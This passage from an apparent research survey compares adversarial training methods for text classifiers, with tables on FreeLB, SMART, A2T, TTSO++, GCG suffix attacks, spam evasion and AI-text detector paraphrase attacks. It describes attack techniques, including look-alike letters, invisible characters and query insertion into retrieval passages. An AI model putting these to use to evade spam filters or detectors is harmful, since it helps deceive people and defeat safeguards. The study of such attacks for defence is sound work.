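| | MNLI | RTE | CoLA | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **BERT-base** | 84.5 | 63.5 | 54.7 | 92.9 |
| **BERT-base with SMART** | 85.6 | 71.2 | 59.1 | 93.0 |
| **RoBERTa-large** | 90.2 | 86.6 | 68.0 | 96.4 |
| **RoBERTa-large with FreeLB** | 90.6 | 88.1 | 71.1 | 96.7 |
| **RoBERTa-large with SMART** | 91.1 | 92.0 | 70.6 | 96.9 |

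The gains are largest on RTE and CoLA, which have 2,500 and 8,500 training texts, and smallest on SST-2, which has 67,000. This suggests that the methods mainly prevent overfitting, where a large model memorises a small training set.

BERT's largest gain from SMART, on RTE, may not require the adversarial penalty. When Jiang and colleagues removed it and kept only the penalty on large updates, accuracy fell from 71.2% to 70.8%, still more than seven points above plain BERT. The adversarial penalty mattered more on MNLI, where removing it eliminated 0.8 of the 1.1 points gained.

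Neither paper's main robustness test used word substitutions. Zhu and colleagues searched for the largest rise in loss that small embedding shifts could cause, using texts that every compared model classified correctly. With FreeLB, the median rise for RoBERTa-large fell from 0.0006 to 0.0001 on CoLA and from 0.010 to 0.004 on MRPC. The model had become smoother around test examples close to the training examples, but all these rises are very small, since with two labels a prediction flips only when the loss exceeds $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

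Jiang and colleagues tested SMART on ANLI, a collection of sentence pairs that people wrote to mislead a model. SMART raised RoBERTa-large's accuracy from 53.7% to 57.1%. ANLI is harder than most tests, but the result gives no attack success rate because the texts are new rather than edited versions of ones the classifier had already labelled correctly.

### Why a small ball may contain no real word

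Zhu and colleagues argue that their attacker is strictly stronger than one who edits text, because it can produce embeddings that no text could. This is true only if the perturbation ball is large enough to also contain the embeddings of the text attacker's words. Otherwise, neither attacker is strictly stronger, because the embedding attacker can make only small changes, though in any direction, while the text attacker can make larger changes but only to the embeddings of actual words.

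A rough calculation shows how small the ball can be. In one check, Zhu and colleagues set the radius to 1% of the length of the whole table of embeddings. Suppose a text has $n$ tokens whose embeddings all have length $a$. The table then has length $a\sqrt n$, and the radius is $0.01\,a\sqrt n$. Two embeddings of length $a$ with cosine similarity $c$ are $a\sqrt{2(1-c)}$ apart. Even if the attacker uses the entire shift on one word, it reaches another word only if

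$$c\;\ge\;1-\frac{n}{20{,}000}$$

To fall inside the ball around a word, another word would need a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.999 in a 20-token text, and about 0.974 in a text of 512 tokens, BERT's limit. Even the strict version of TextFooler that Morris and colleagues built in 2020 accepted replacement words with a similarity of 0.9, though it used different word vectors. A ball of this size around "Nice" is unlikely to contain "Pleasant", let alone "Fantastic".

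Training inside the ball can still help indirectly by flattening the loss near "Nice". If the loss stayed equally flat all the way to "Fantastic", swapping the words would do little harm. But the training covers only points inside the ball, and the loss may rise steeply just outside it. Enlarging the ball until it reaches the synonyms may also bring in words with other meanings, which would train the classifier to ignore differences that matter.

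### Training on edited text

An alternative is to train on real edited texts. In the simplest form, plain augmentation, the developer attacks a trained classifier once, adds the successful adversarial examples to the training set with their original labels, and trains again. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) made this easy to try by collecting 16 published attacks in one software toolkit, with modules for augmentation and adversarial training.

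The examples used in plain augmentation become outdated. They fooled the old classifier, but once the new one has learned to handle them, other edits may work instead. Adversarial training proper therefore repeats the attack against the current version of the model. This is slow with TextFooler, which queries the model once per word just to rank the words. A2T, an attack designed for use in training, avoids these queries by using gradients.

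*Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, the 2021 paper behind A2T, reports large reductions in attack success. These are success rates against BERT for one of *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021)'s own two attacks, with the first row calculated from the reductions it gives:

| | IMDb | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary training** | 43% | 21% | 25% | 53% |
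| **A2T training** | 12.7% | 13.2% | 11.5% | 15.6% |

The reduction is about 70% on IMDb and SNLI but only 37% on MR, where the texts are single sentences. The same paper collected 1,000 adversarial examples for each dataset that had fooled the ordinary BERT, and tested the A2T-trained model on them. It correctly labelled 95% of the IMDb examples made with A2T and 66% of those for MR. This test is easier to pass because nobody had searched for edits that would fool the A2T-trained model.

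Every edited text used in training consists of actual words, so the empty-ball problem does not arise. But the training covers only the edits the attack finds, and it inherits the attack's mistakes. If a word swap turns praise into criticism, keeping the original label trains the classifier on a wrong label. Hauser and colleagues' finding that people rejected most of TextFooler's word swaps therefore matters for defending classifiers as well as for counting successful attacks.

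*destroR* (Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues, 2025) tested three mixtures of edited training texts on five encoders that classify sentiment in Bangla. One contained paraphrases, another contained texts translated into English and back, and the third combined all the types of attack in the study. The combined mixture gave the lowest attack success rates, but the differences were modest. TextFooler succeeded 30.9% of the time, compared with 33.5% after training on paraphrases alone, and BAE succeeded 51.7% of the time, compared with 56.2%. The researchers did not attack the same models without adversarial training, so these figures don't show how much any of the mixtures helped.

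The choice of encoder made a bigger difference. On average across the mixtures, BAE flipped 64.2% of BanglishBERT's correct labels and 40.2% of the correct labels from MuRIL, an encoder pretrained on Indian languages. Both use bidirectional attention, so something else must explain the 24-point gap, such as their vocabulary or pretraining data. Ahmed and colleagues suspect the vocabulary. They trained each model with only one random seed, but the ranking was similar across attacks.

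### Training over a word's synonyms

ASCC and DNE, two methods from 2021, combine a search in embedding space with real words. As Wang and Lin (2025) explain in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, they replace the ball with the convex hull of a word's synonyms, which is the region spanned by the embeddings of those words. If word $w$ has the permitted versions $w_1,\dots,w_m$, including itself, the region is

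$$\left\{\sum_{j=1}^m\lambda_j\,e_{w_j}\;:\;\lambda_j\ge0,\;\sum_{j=1}^m\lambda_j=1\right\}$$

where $e_{w_j}$ is the embedding of $w_j$. With "Nice", "Pleasant" and "Decent", the region is a triangle with one word at each corner. A typical point inside it might be 50% "Nice", 30% "Pleasant" and 20% "Decent". That mixture is no word, but the attacker can reach every corner, however far apart the corners are.

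Unlike testing words one by one, this approach can use gradients to adjust the mixture for every word at once. A text with ten replaceable words and five versions of each has nearly 10 million possible edited forms, far too many to try. Because a transformer's loss is not linear across the region, its highest point may not be at a corner, where the real texts are. The search can therefore end at a mixture of words, and the classifier then trains on an input that no attacker could write.

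These methods need the synonym lists before training starts. A substitute missing from the list may lie outside the region, and a misspelling almost certainly does. Wang and Lin object that defenders should not have to know how an attacker will choose synonyms. The objection is fair for an open platform, although a partial list could still help if most attackers use similar words. A list that is too broad also causes problems, because a classifier trained to treat "decent" and "nice" as interchangeable will lose some of its ability to tell a good review from a lukewarm one.

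### BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa with and without defences

The results for FreeLB, SMART and A2T come from the teams that developed them. Wang and Lin compared several defences under the same conditions. They used the full test sets of four classification datasets and the standard settings of two attacks, TextFooler and TextBugger (which edits both characters and words). Their comparison included three methods that train on shifted embeddings (PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT), but not SMART, A2T, ASCC or DNE.

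They also tested methods that involve no attack during training. Label smoothing tells the model to aim for a probability of, say, 90% for the correct label instead of 100%. Temperature scaling divides the model's scores by a large number during training, and Wang and Lin propose a version, TTSO++, that varies this number with the model's uncertainty. Each cell gives accuracy on SST-2 without an attack, under TextFooler and under TextBugger, in that order:

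| Defence | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 91.5, 6.6, 28.1% | 93.8, 7.8, 31.5% | 95.2, 8.6, 39.7% |
| **PGD** | 92.6, 8.7, 34.3% | 94.3, 8.8, 34.2% | 94.7, 8.7, 38.9% |
| **FreeLB** | 92.0, 8.6, 31.8% | 95.1, 6.4, 36.9% | 95.2, 10.3, 44.1% |
| **TAVAT** | 92.6, 10.7, 34.3% | 95.2, 9.2, 37.4% | 95.8, 11.0, 47.0% |
| **Label smoothing** | 91.8, 12.3, 39.2% | 94.3, 11.6, 44.8% | 95.2, 22.2, 54.5% |
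| **TTSO++** | 91.8, 43.3, 53.3% | 94.8, 48.9, 59.9% | 95.6, 56.1, 66.2% |

FreeLB raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler by 2.0 points and lowered RoBERTa's by 1.4. Differences this small are weak evidence that FreeLB had an effect, because with 1,821 test texts, the difference between two accuracies near 7% has a standard error of almost 1 point from sampling alone. The benchmark also gives only one figure for each setting, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

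Averaging over the three models and all four datasets gives a steadier picture. The last column is the training time for RoBERTa on SST-2, relative to ordinary fine-tuning:

| Defence | No attack | TextFooler | TextBugger | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 90.6% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 1 |
| **PGD** | 90.4% | 17.2% | 27.9% | 6.3 |
| **FreeLB** | 90.9% | 17.6% | 28.8% | 2.6 |
| **TAVAT** | 90.9% | 19.2% | 30.5% | 4.2 |
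| **Label smoothing** | 90.7% | 22.0% | 33.4% | 1.1 |
| **TTSO++** | 90.5% | 48.9% | 52.0% | 1.1 |

Three methods that train on shifted embeddings improved accuracy under TextFooler by 1.4 to 3.4 points, but the attacks still flipped most correct predictions. Label smoothing did better than all three, although it takes almost no extra time and does not search for harmful shifts.

The settings may explain these results. Wang and Lin allowed shifts of up to length 1, but started from a random shift of about 0.05 and took five steps of 0.03. If each step has a fixed length, as in the formula for PGD, the total shift can't exceed about 0.20, so the model never trained on most of the permitted ball. Larger steps might have helped. The results are therefore evidence against these methods as people normally run them, but not necessarily against training on shifted embeddings in general.

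TTSO++ has far better figures, but this may be partly because it makes the classifier's probabilities uninformative. TextFooler relies on those probabilities to guide its search, so it can fail to find harmful edits even when they exist.

Newer encoders are somewhat more accurate under attack. Without a defence, average accuracy under TextBugger was 21.6% for BERT, 26.1% for RoBERTa and 29.4% for DeBERTa. The order is the same for TextFooler, with smaller gaps. All three use bidirectional attention, and the difference between BERT and DeBERTa is larger than the benefit of FreeLB for any of them. On BGE-M3, an encoder about five times the size of BERT-base, FreeLB did not improve accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler (6.4%, compared with 6.6% without it).

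### What the defences cost

PGD with five steps needs about six passes through the model where ordinary training needs one, which matches its measured training time of 6.3 times that of ordinary training. FreeLB should save only the last of these passes, but it took 2.6 times as long as ordinary training. The number of passes does not explain the gap between the two methods, so differences in software or settings probably contributed. The multiples also vary with the dataset. On MRPC, PGD took 10.2 times as long as ordinary training and FreeLB took 3.1 times as long.

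A penalty that takes less compute sometimes achieves the same result as FreeLB. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), which describes a classifier for logical arguments, reports the same ranking score of 57.53 for FreeLB and for a simpler penalty on inconsistent predictions. The developers then did not use FreeLB for their large model because of its training time. The score measures task performance, not resistance to attack, but the result shows why a method that multiplies training time has to offer more than a small gain in accuracy.

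Training on edited text requires extra computation to run an attack, and the amount depends on how many words the attack tries. Methods based on synonyms also need someone to prepare the synonym lists, but only once. These defences need not slow down the finished classifier, unlike ProTransformer's modified attention layer.

### Model size and adversarial training in decoders

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, ran the largest of these experiments, but only on decoders. They added classification heads to Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion, then trained each model on 20,000 examples. The tasks included detecting spam, judging film reviews, choosing the less harmful of two chatbot conversations, and deciding whether two passwords match.

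The attacks leave the original text unchanged and add a string of tokens at the end. The main one, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds ten tokens. In each round it uses gradients to find promising replacements for single tokens, tests a sample of them, and keeps the best. The result is gibberish, such as "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick wretched" after an ordinary email. A person would notice it at once but would still see that the email isn't spam.

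Without adversarial training, larger models were often more robust. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, it succeeded more often against the model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. When the task was to decide which of two words is longer, size made no difference. The trend was even weaker for Qwen2.5.

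Howe and colleagues ran adversarial training in rounds. In each round, they attacked 200 training examples using the current model and added the results to a growing pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples, a mix of clean texts and attacked texts from the pool, favoring attacked texts that were recent or difficult for the model. They also strengthened the attack over the rounds, from 8 iterations to 64, because an attack of fixed strength soon stopped succeeding.

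Five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they took more computation overall because each round required much more.

### The attacker's compute and the defender's

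An attacker can also spend more. Howe and colleagues found that the success rate rose smoothly with the computation spent on the attack, both before and after adversarial training. They therefore asked how much computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time, and how this amount grows as the defender trains for longer. On a graph with logarithmic scales the relationship was roughly a straight line, which means that

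$$A\approx c\,D^{\,s}$$

where $D$ is the computation spent on adversarial training, $A$ is what the attacker needs for one text, and $c$ and $s$ are constants for a given model. If $s$ were 1, doubling the defence would double the cost of the attack. For every model size they studied, $s$ was below 1. With an invented value of $s=0.5$, a defender who spends four times as much only doubles the attacker's cost.

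The comparison covers how fast the attacker's and defender's compute grow, not how much each uses in total. A defender trains the classifier once, whereas the attacker must use compute on every text, so a classifier could take too much compute to be worth attacking even with $s$ below 1. Attacking larger models also took more compute for a given amount of adversarial training. Howe and colleagues suggest that the defender could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues, but that extrapolates beyond the models they trained.

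### What the decoder results can tell us about encoders

Adversarial training works the same way with any attention mask. An encoder can also train in rounds on fresh attacks, and BERT and its successors fall within the size range of the Pythia models. An encoder would therefore probably become much more resistant to the attack it trains on, and a larger encoder would probably not be automatically safer.

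The exact figures are unlikely to hold for encoders, partly because of where the attack places its tokens. In a decoder, the causal mask prevents tokens added at the end from changing the vectors for the original email, so the model could learn to resist the attack by giving less weight to the last few tokens before the readout. In an encoder, the added tokens can affect every vector, so this kind of resistance might be harder to learn. When Howe and colleagues moved the attack to the beginning of the text, where it can affect all the later vectors in a decoder too, none of their trained models resisted it reliably. This fits the explanation, but the models also hadn't been trained on attacks in that position.

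Adversarial training cut GCG's success rate against decoders by more than 70 points on some tasks, while FreeLB raised the encoders' accuracy under TextFooler by less than 2 points. Howe and colleagues trained their models on attacked texts and tested them with the same attack, whereas Wang and Lin trained theirs on shifted embeddings and tested them with edited words. When BERT was trained on A2T's word swaps and faced a similar attack, the attack's success rate on IMDb fell from 43% to 13%. How closely the training resembles the test could therefore explain much of the difference between the decoder and encoder results, without any contribution from the attention mask. These results do not show that decoders are easier to defend.

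## Tests of adversarially trained classifiers against other attacks

Howe and colleagues' decoders learned to resist gibberish added at the end of a text, but did not reliably resist it at the beginning. Real attackers choose their own edits, so developers need to know how a classifier handles edits missing from its training data. They also need to know whether high accuracy under attack means harmful edits are rare or only that the attack failed to find them.

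### Spam messages with edited characters

Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, used text-message spam to study the first problem. They fine-tuned a small BERT with 4 layers and 28.8 million parameters on about 57,000 messages, then edited a separate sample of spam in nine ways. Five of the edits make a small visible change to words common in spam, such as deleting a letter or adding a space. A sixth replaces whole words with similar ones. The other three exploit the way computers encode text. They insert invisible characters, replace letters with look-alikes from another script (such as a Cyrillic "a" for a Latin one), or add control codes that reverse the order of letters on screen.

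They then retrained the model in two ways, each time adding edited copies of 10% of the training spam. One version trained on all the edits. The other trained only on inserted letters and invisible characters, so seven of the nine edits were new to it. The models caught the following shares of the edited spam:

| Edit | Ordinary BERT | Trained on two edits | Trained on all edits |
|---|---|---|---|
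| **Inserted letter (in both training sets)** | 96.9% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| **Invisible characters (in both training sets)** | 94.9% | 98.7% | 94.6% |
| **Deleted letter** | 95.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| **Swapped letters** | 95.9% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| **Keyboard substitutes, such as "0" for "o"** | 96.4% | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| **Replaced word** | 97.2% | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| **Added space** | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
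| **Reversed display order** | 86.5% | 94.2% | 98.2% |
| **Look-alike letters** | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% |

The model trained on two edits was at most 2.3 points behind the fully trained model on the five new edits that resemble inserted letters, but 19.8 points behind on look-alike letters. Salman and colleagues conclude that robustness carries over within a family of edits but much less to edits that work through character encoding.

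The small gaps are partly due to ordinary BERT already catching 94 to 97% of the spam with similar edits, which left little to gain. On added spaces, training on two edits gained half as much as full training (2.3 of 4.6 points). On look-alike letters, it gained about two thirds as much (38.4 of 58.2 points). By this measure, robustness carried over better to look-alike letters than to added spaces, and the remaining gap on look-alike letters is large mainly because ordinary BERT started so low.

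Gaps of a few points are also unreliable in this experiment. The fully trained model caught 4.1 points less spam with invisible characters than the other retrained model, although both had trained on that edit. Salman and colleagues used one random seed, and a different seed might have reversed their order. The 19.8-point gap is much too large to be explained by the choice of seed. Salman and colleagues report a sample of 300 messages, but their percentages fit a sample of 392 (e.g. 99.74% is 391 out of 392). With either sample size, the sampling error on the 19.8-point gap is only 2 or 3 points.

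A more serious limitation is that every model was tested on the same edited messages, so the scores are probably higher than they would be if the attack were rerun against each model.

Look-alike letters are a practical threat. Salman and colleagues sent ten messages with each type of encoding-based edit to an Android phone and an iPhone. The look-alike letters and invisible characters arrived intact, but the reversed text did not, so a spammer could not use that edit in text messages.

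One defense against unfamiliar edits combined the model trained on two edits with two older kinds of classifier and flagged a message if any of the three did. It caught 88.6% of the spam with look-alike letters but also flagged 2.9% of legitimate messages, compared with 0.8% for the fully trained BERT alone. Adding look-alike letters to the training data worked better but requires the developer to anticipate the attack.

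### From misspellings to word swaps

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, provide a harder test of transfer, because they attacked each retrained model afresh. They added misspelled texts made with DeepWordBug to DeBERTa's training data, then ran DeepWordBug and three word-substitution attacks. In each cell, the first number is accuracy under attack with ordinary training, and the second is accuracy after training on misspellings:

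| Attack | Film reviews | Emotions in tweets | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepWordBug (misspellings)** | 20.1 → 37.4% | 8.3 → 29.5% | 46.2 → 56.4% |
| **TextFooler (word swaps)** | 17.8 → 22.4% | 5.8 → 4.7% | 31.6 → 33.9% |
| **PWWS (word swaps)** | 20.4 → 26.1% | 11.8 → 9.3% | 42.3 → 50.3% |
| **BAE (word swaps)** | 31.4 → 34.7% | 30.2 → 31.5% | 78.5 → 74.6% |

The adversarial training raised accuracy under DeepWordBug by 10 to 21 points. Its effect on accuracy under word swaps ranged from a gain of 8 points to a loss of 4. This limited transfer isn't surprising, because a classifier can learn that "moive" probably means "movie" without learning to treat "gratis" as a replacement for "free".

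Even against misspellings, the adversarially trained model misclassified most of the film reviews and tweets. The training was plain data augmentation, so DeepWordBug could search for new edits that would fool it.

### Inserted text

An attacker can also add new words without changing the existing ones. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) compared both kinds of attack on models that give texts a score instead of a label. Only one of the three types they tested, a retriever, was an encoder. It finds passages relevant to a search query and uses E5, a version of BERT-base. The retriever averages the final token vectors to get one vector for the query and one for each passage, then scores each passage by how closely its vector aligns with the query's. The other two types were decoders: a Qwen3-based reranker, which processes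 the query and a passage together, and Llama-based reward models, which score chatbot replies.

Tamber and colleagues also tested attacks that edit existing words, starting with an irrelevant passage and changing it step by step until it ranked first. One attack made simple character and word edits, such as deleting a letter or duplicating a word. Another, HotFlip, used gradients to choose replacement tokens. A third took replacements from a masked language model. At each step, the search kept the 16 best versions and tried 16 further edits of each, for up to 512 steps. With so many edits allowed, nearly every attack on the retriever succeeded, so the average number of steps is more informative than the success rate.

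They also tested two kinds of insertion. In one, they added an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage and counted any rise in its score as a success. In the other, they inserted the search query itself into an irrelevant passage and counted a success if the passage ranked first. The retriever's results at medium training strength were:

| Training | Steps: simple edits | Steps: HotFlip | Steps: masked-word model | Success: inserted sentence | Success: inserted query |
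|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No adversarial training** | 62.7 | 16.2 | 33.9 | 31.2% | 4.3% |
| **Simple edits** | 161 | 20.3 | 38.5 | 29.5% | 3.5% |
| **HotFlip swaps** | 66.4 | 18.4 | 35.2 | 30.2% | 3.7% |
| **Embedding shifts (PGD)** | 80.2 | 17.4 | 36.2 | 28.2% | 4.0% |
| **Inserted text** | 63.8 | 16.0 | 33.9 | 10.2% | 1.7% |
| **Combined** | 163 | 24.2 | 44.0 | 10.4% | 1.3% |

Training on simple edits gave the retriever the best protection of any single method against all three word-editing attacks, including HotFlip. Training on HotFlip raised the number of steps HotFlip needed by only about two. The three methods that train on edits or embedding shifts each reduced the success of inserted sentences by at most 3 points, while training on inserted text reduced it by 21.

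A likely reason is the size of the change. The training penalises the model when a single small edit raises a passage's score, but an insertion adds many words at once. Suppose a passage has 80 tokens, each contributing 0.1 to an average relevance score (the numbers are invented). If an attacker swaps one token for another that contributes 0.9, the average rises from 0.10 to 0.11. Inserting a ten-word query whose tokens each contribute 0.9 raises it to

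$$\frac{80\times0.1+10\times0.9}{90}\approx0.19$$

which is about nine times as large a rise. A model that has learned to resist the first change has had no practice with the second. The arithmetic leaves out attention, which would also let the inserted tokens alter the vectors of the original ones.

Tamber and colleagues also varied the strength of each training method. For the retriever, stronger training on simple edits, HotFlip swaps or embedding shifts tended to go with slightly fewer successful insertions. For the decoders, stronger training sometimes went with more successful insertions. For instance, training the reranker on simple edits raised the success rate of inserted sentences from 21.1% to 23.0%.

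The combined method trains on all four kinds of change in the table. For the retriever, it gave the best or nearly the best result against every attack, and the average score on ordinary search tests rose slightly, from 57.0 to 57.7. It also reduced the success of inserted sentences from 21.1% to 0.3% for the reranker and from 2.3% to 0.03% for the reward model. So training on several kinds of change need not weaken protection against any one attack by much. The training slowed word-editing attacks on the retriever, but they still succeeded at least 93% of the time.

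### Paraphrases of machine-written text

Training a classifier on an attack doesn't guarantee that it will resist that attack. In *Modeling the Attack*, Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues (2025) trained ModernBERT to distinguish news articles written by people from those generated by 13 language models. They added machine-written texts with character, word and sentence edits, including paraphrases, to the training data, then measured how much edited machine text the model detected.

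A detector that accuses human writers of using AI can do real harm, so Teja and colleagues set its threshold to flag only a small share of human texts. At thresholds that wrongly flag 5% and 1% of them, the detector caught these shares of the machine-written texts:

| Edit | 5% false alarms | 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| **Invisible characters** | 99.3% | 98.7% |
| **Deleted characters** | 90.5% | 84.3% |
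| **Keyboard typos** | 85.4% | 70.0% |
| **Look-alike letters** | 74.3% | 43.5% |
| **Synonyms** | 88.3% | 69.6% |
| **Paraphrase** | 69.5% | 51.2% |
| **Mixture of sentence-level edits** | 65.4% | 48.8% |

Before adversarial training, ModernBERT caught 94.3% of unedited machine text at the 1% threshold. The results only partly support Teja and colleagues' conclusion that adversarial training protects against superficial noise but fails against changes that preserve meaning. The detector handled most character edits better than paraphrases, but at the 1% threshold it did worse on look-alike letters than on paraphrases, although look-alike letters leave the wording unchanged.

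The 1% figures are also imprecise because the test set has only about 109 human texts, a tenth of the dataset's 1,087. One per cent of 109 is roughly one text, so the threshold depends on one or two unusual articles. The 5% figures are steadier, and at that level paraphrase does more damage than the other edit.

Paraphrasing is an especially difficult attack for detectors of machine-written text. A paraphrased film review still contains the praise or criticism that determines its label, but the evidence that a machine wrote an article is largely in its word choice and sentence patterns, which a paraphrase replaces. The detector may fail because much of that evidence is gone. The experiment doesn't show how much adversarial training helped, because Teja and colleagues did not report how ordinary ModernBERT performs on the edited texts.

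The researchers propose a rival method, PIFE, so they had an interest in showing that standard adversarial training falls short. PIFE converts each text to a standardised form, measures how far the original differs from it, and gives the classifier these measurements along with the text. At the 1% threshold, the classifier caught 85.4% of paraphrased texts and 92.1% of texts with look-alike letters.

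Standardising a text makes sense against look-alike letters, but it seems less likely to expose a fluent paraphrase. The training data contained edited machine texts but no edited human ones, so a classifier could learn to treat signs of editing as signs of machine authorship and might flag a person's article for containing typos. Teja and colleagues leave for future work any test against an attacker who tries to keep PIFE's measurements small.

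### How extreme confidence can hide a weakness

All these tests depend on an attack finding harmful edits when they exist. Raina and colleagues show that a classifier can appear robust simply because its confidence is extreme.

Softmax converts a classifier's scores for its two labels, called logits, into probabilities. If $l_1$ is the logit of the predicted label and $l_2$ is the other, then

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(l_1-l_2)/T}}$$

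where $T$ is a number called the temperature, normally 1. A lower temperature pushes the probability towards 1, and a very high one pushes it towards 0.5. Changing the temperature never changes the predicted label, because it doesn't affect which logit is larger.

TextFooler needs the probabilities to change when it deletes words, because it uses those changes to decide which words to replace. Suppose a classifier gives the café review logits of 3 for "positive" and 0 for "negative". A second classifier is identical except that it multiplies both logits by 20, which is the same as setting $T$ to 0.05. The numbers are invented:

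| Text | Logits | Probability of "positive" | Logits × 20 | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 3 and 0 | 0.953 | 60 and 0 | 1.000 |
| **Without "free"** | 2.5 and 0 | 0.924 | 50 and 0 | 1.000 |
| **Without "Nice"** | 1 and 0 | 0.731 | 20 and 0 | 1.000 |

With the first classifier, deleting "Nice" lowers the probability by 0.222 and deleting "free" lowers it by 0.029, so TextFooler starts with "Nice". With the second, the largest change is about two billionths, which the 32-bit arithmetic common in these models rounds to zero, so TextFooler cannot rank the words by importance. It also cannot identify which replacements bring the text closer to a negative label. Yet the two classifiers assign the same label to every text, so the same edits fool both.

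Attacks that use gradients of the probability have the same problem. The gradient with respect to an input $x$ is

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x}=\frac{p(1-p)}{T}\cdot\frac{\partial(l_1-l_2)}{\partial x}$$

For the original review, the factor $p(1-p)/T$ is 0.045 in the first classifier and about $2\times10^{-25}$ in the second. Researchers call this gradient masking.

An attacker who can see the logits can undo the effect by dividing them by 20. The logits 60 and 20 return to 3 and 1, the probabilities return to 0.953 and 0.731, and the attack can again identify "Nice" as the most important word. The attacker doesn't need to know the number 20 in advance. Raina and colleagues choose the divisor, called the temperature, that makes the probabilities best fit the correct labels on a separate set of texts. They then run the attack on the rescaled outputs and test the edited texts on the original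 classifier.

### The drop after correction

Developers can make a classifier extremely confident by accident. Raina and colleagues found that one cause is gradient normalisation, a training step that rescales every weight update to the same length. It raised DeBERTa's average confidence from 97.1% to almost 100% on unedited film reviews, and from 86.0% to 99.9% on texts edited by PWWS.

One method with this step is DDi-AT, which trains on several harmful embedding shifts for each text. It appeared to triple DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler. These are the accuracies on film reviews before and after rescaling:

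| Training | TextFooler: before | TextFooler: after | DeepWordBug: before | DeepWordBug: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary** | 17.8% | 17.8% | 20.1% | 20.1% |
| **Ordinary, with logits scaled up afterwards** | 54.4% | 17.8% | 65.6% | 21.6% |
| **Ordinary, with gradient normalisation** | 47.2% | 18.8% | 59.1% | 21.1% |
| **DDi-AT** | 56.5% | 18.4% | 66.7% | 22.9% |
| **PGD, with gradient normalisation** | 58.0% | 17.7% | 67.0% | 25.7% |
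| **PGD, without gradient normalisation** | 19.9% | 19.9% | 26.1% | 26.1% |

Correcting the model's confidence reduced DDi-AT's accuracy under TextFooler from 56.5% to 18.4%, less than one percentage point above that of an ordinarily trained model. Ordinary training with gradient normalisation also produced most of the gain seen before the correction, so adversarial training contributed little to it.

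Raina and colleagues also checked the explanation directly by comparing how TextFooler ranked the words in each review for ordinary DeBERTa and for the version with scaled-up logits. The rankings should have been identical, but their average correlation was 0.29.

The original BERT shows the same effect. Scaling up its logits raised its accuracy under TextFooler from 21.0% to 45.8%. None of this increase can reflect real robustness, because the scaling didn't change any of the model's predicted labels.

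Rescaling barely changed the results for PGD and FreeLB without gradient normalisation, or for training on misspellings, so these gains from adversarial training are real. They are small, at 2 to 5 points under TextFooler.

Attackers can't always apply this correction. It requires the logits, or probabilities with enough decimal places to recover them, and a public service may return only a label or a rounded score. Raina and colleagues also attacked the DDi-AT model without the correction, using texts that had fooled ordinary DeBERTa. The model correctly labelled 52.5% of those made with TextFooler, compared with 18.4% under the corrected attack. Its extreme confidence can therefore slow down an attacker with limited access, but the harmful edits still work for anyone who finds them another way.

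Raising the temperature during training can also produce a real improvement in robustness. At a high temperature, the model has to push its logits further apart to reach the same loss, which may move texts away from the boundary between labels. With a training temperature of 200, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 18.8% to 26.8% after correction, while accuracy on unedited reviews fell by 1 point. Wang and Lin measured a much larger average gain of 33 points for TTSO++, another temperature method, but they used different models and datasets.

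### Whether bidirectional attention explains the failures

None of these experiments shows that bidirectional attention caused a failure. They did not compare models that differed only in the attention mask, and most of the failures have a more direct explanation.

The choice of training edits explains much of the weak transfer. BERT became robust to look-alike letters once Salman and colleagues included them in training, and the retriever became much more robust to insertions after training on them. Look-alike letters probably did so much damage because a word with a Cyrillic letter no longer matches its usual entry in the tokeniser's vocabulary. A CNN and fastText, which have no self-attention, caught 32% and 33% of the spam containing these letters, compared with 41% for ordinary BERT. Publicly available BERT-style spam classifiers all use bidirectional attention, yet they caught anywhere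 from 18% to 71%.

The ModernBERT detector's training data included paraphrases, so its trouble with them needs a different explanation. Detectors that rely on the word probabilities of large language models did far worse. One of them, Binoculars, caught 85.7% of unedited machine text at the 1% threshold but only 0.5% after a mixture of sentence-level edits. Binoculars had no adversarial training, so the comparison is unfair, but its results show that encoders aren't the only detectors with this weakness. The false gains from extreme confidence arise after the last attention layer, when the classifier turns logits into probabilities.

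The causal mask could matter most for attacks that insert text. After combined training, inserted sentences still raised the encoder's score 10.4% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the two decoders. The mask may have helped the decoders by preventing an inserted sentence from changing the vectors of the words before it. But the encoder, a retriever, was also much smaller than the decoders, and it had to summarise each passage without access to the query, so its summary could not reflect whether an added sentence was relevant. To separate these causes, an experimenter could train two retrievers of the same size, one an encoder and the other a decoder, both with the mean readout, and insert the same sentences at the beginning and end of each passage. If the mask matters, the decoder's advantage should be largest for insertions at the end.

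## Proofs of robustness for individual inputs

A robustness certificate for a text $x$ is a proof that the classifier gives the same label to $x$ and to every text in $S(x)$, the set of texts an attacker can produce from $x$ by any permitted combination of edits. A failed attack does not prove this, because the search may have missed a combination that changes the label.

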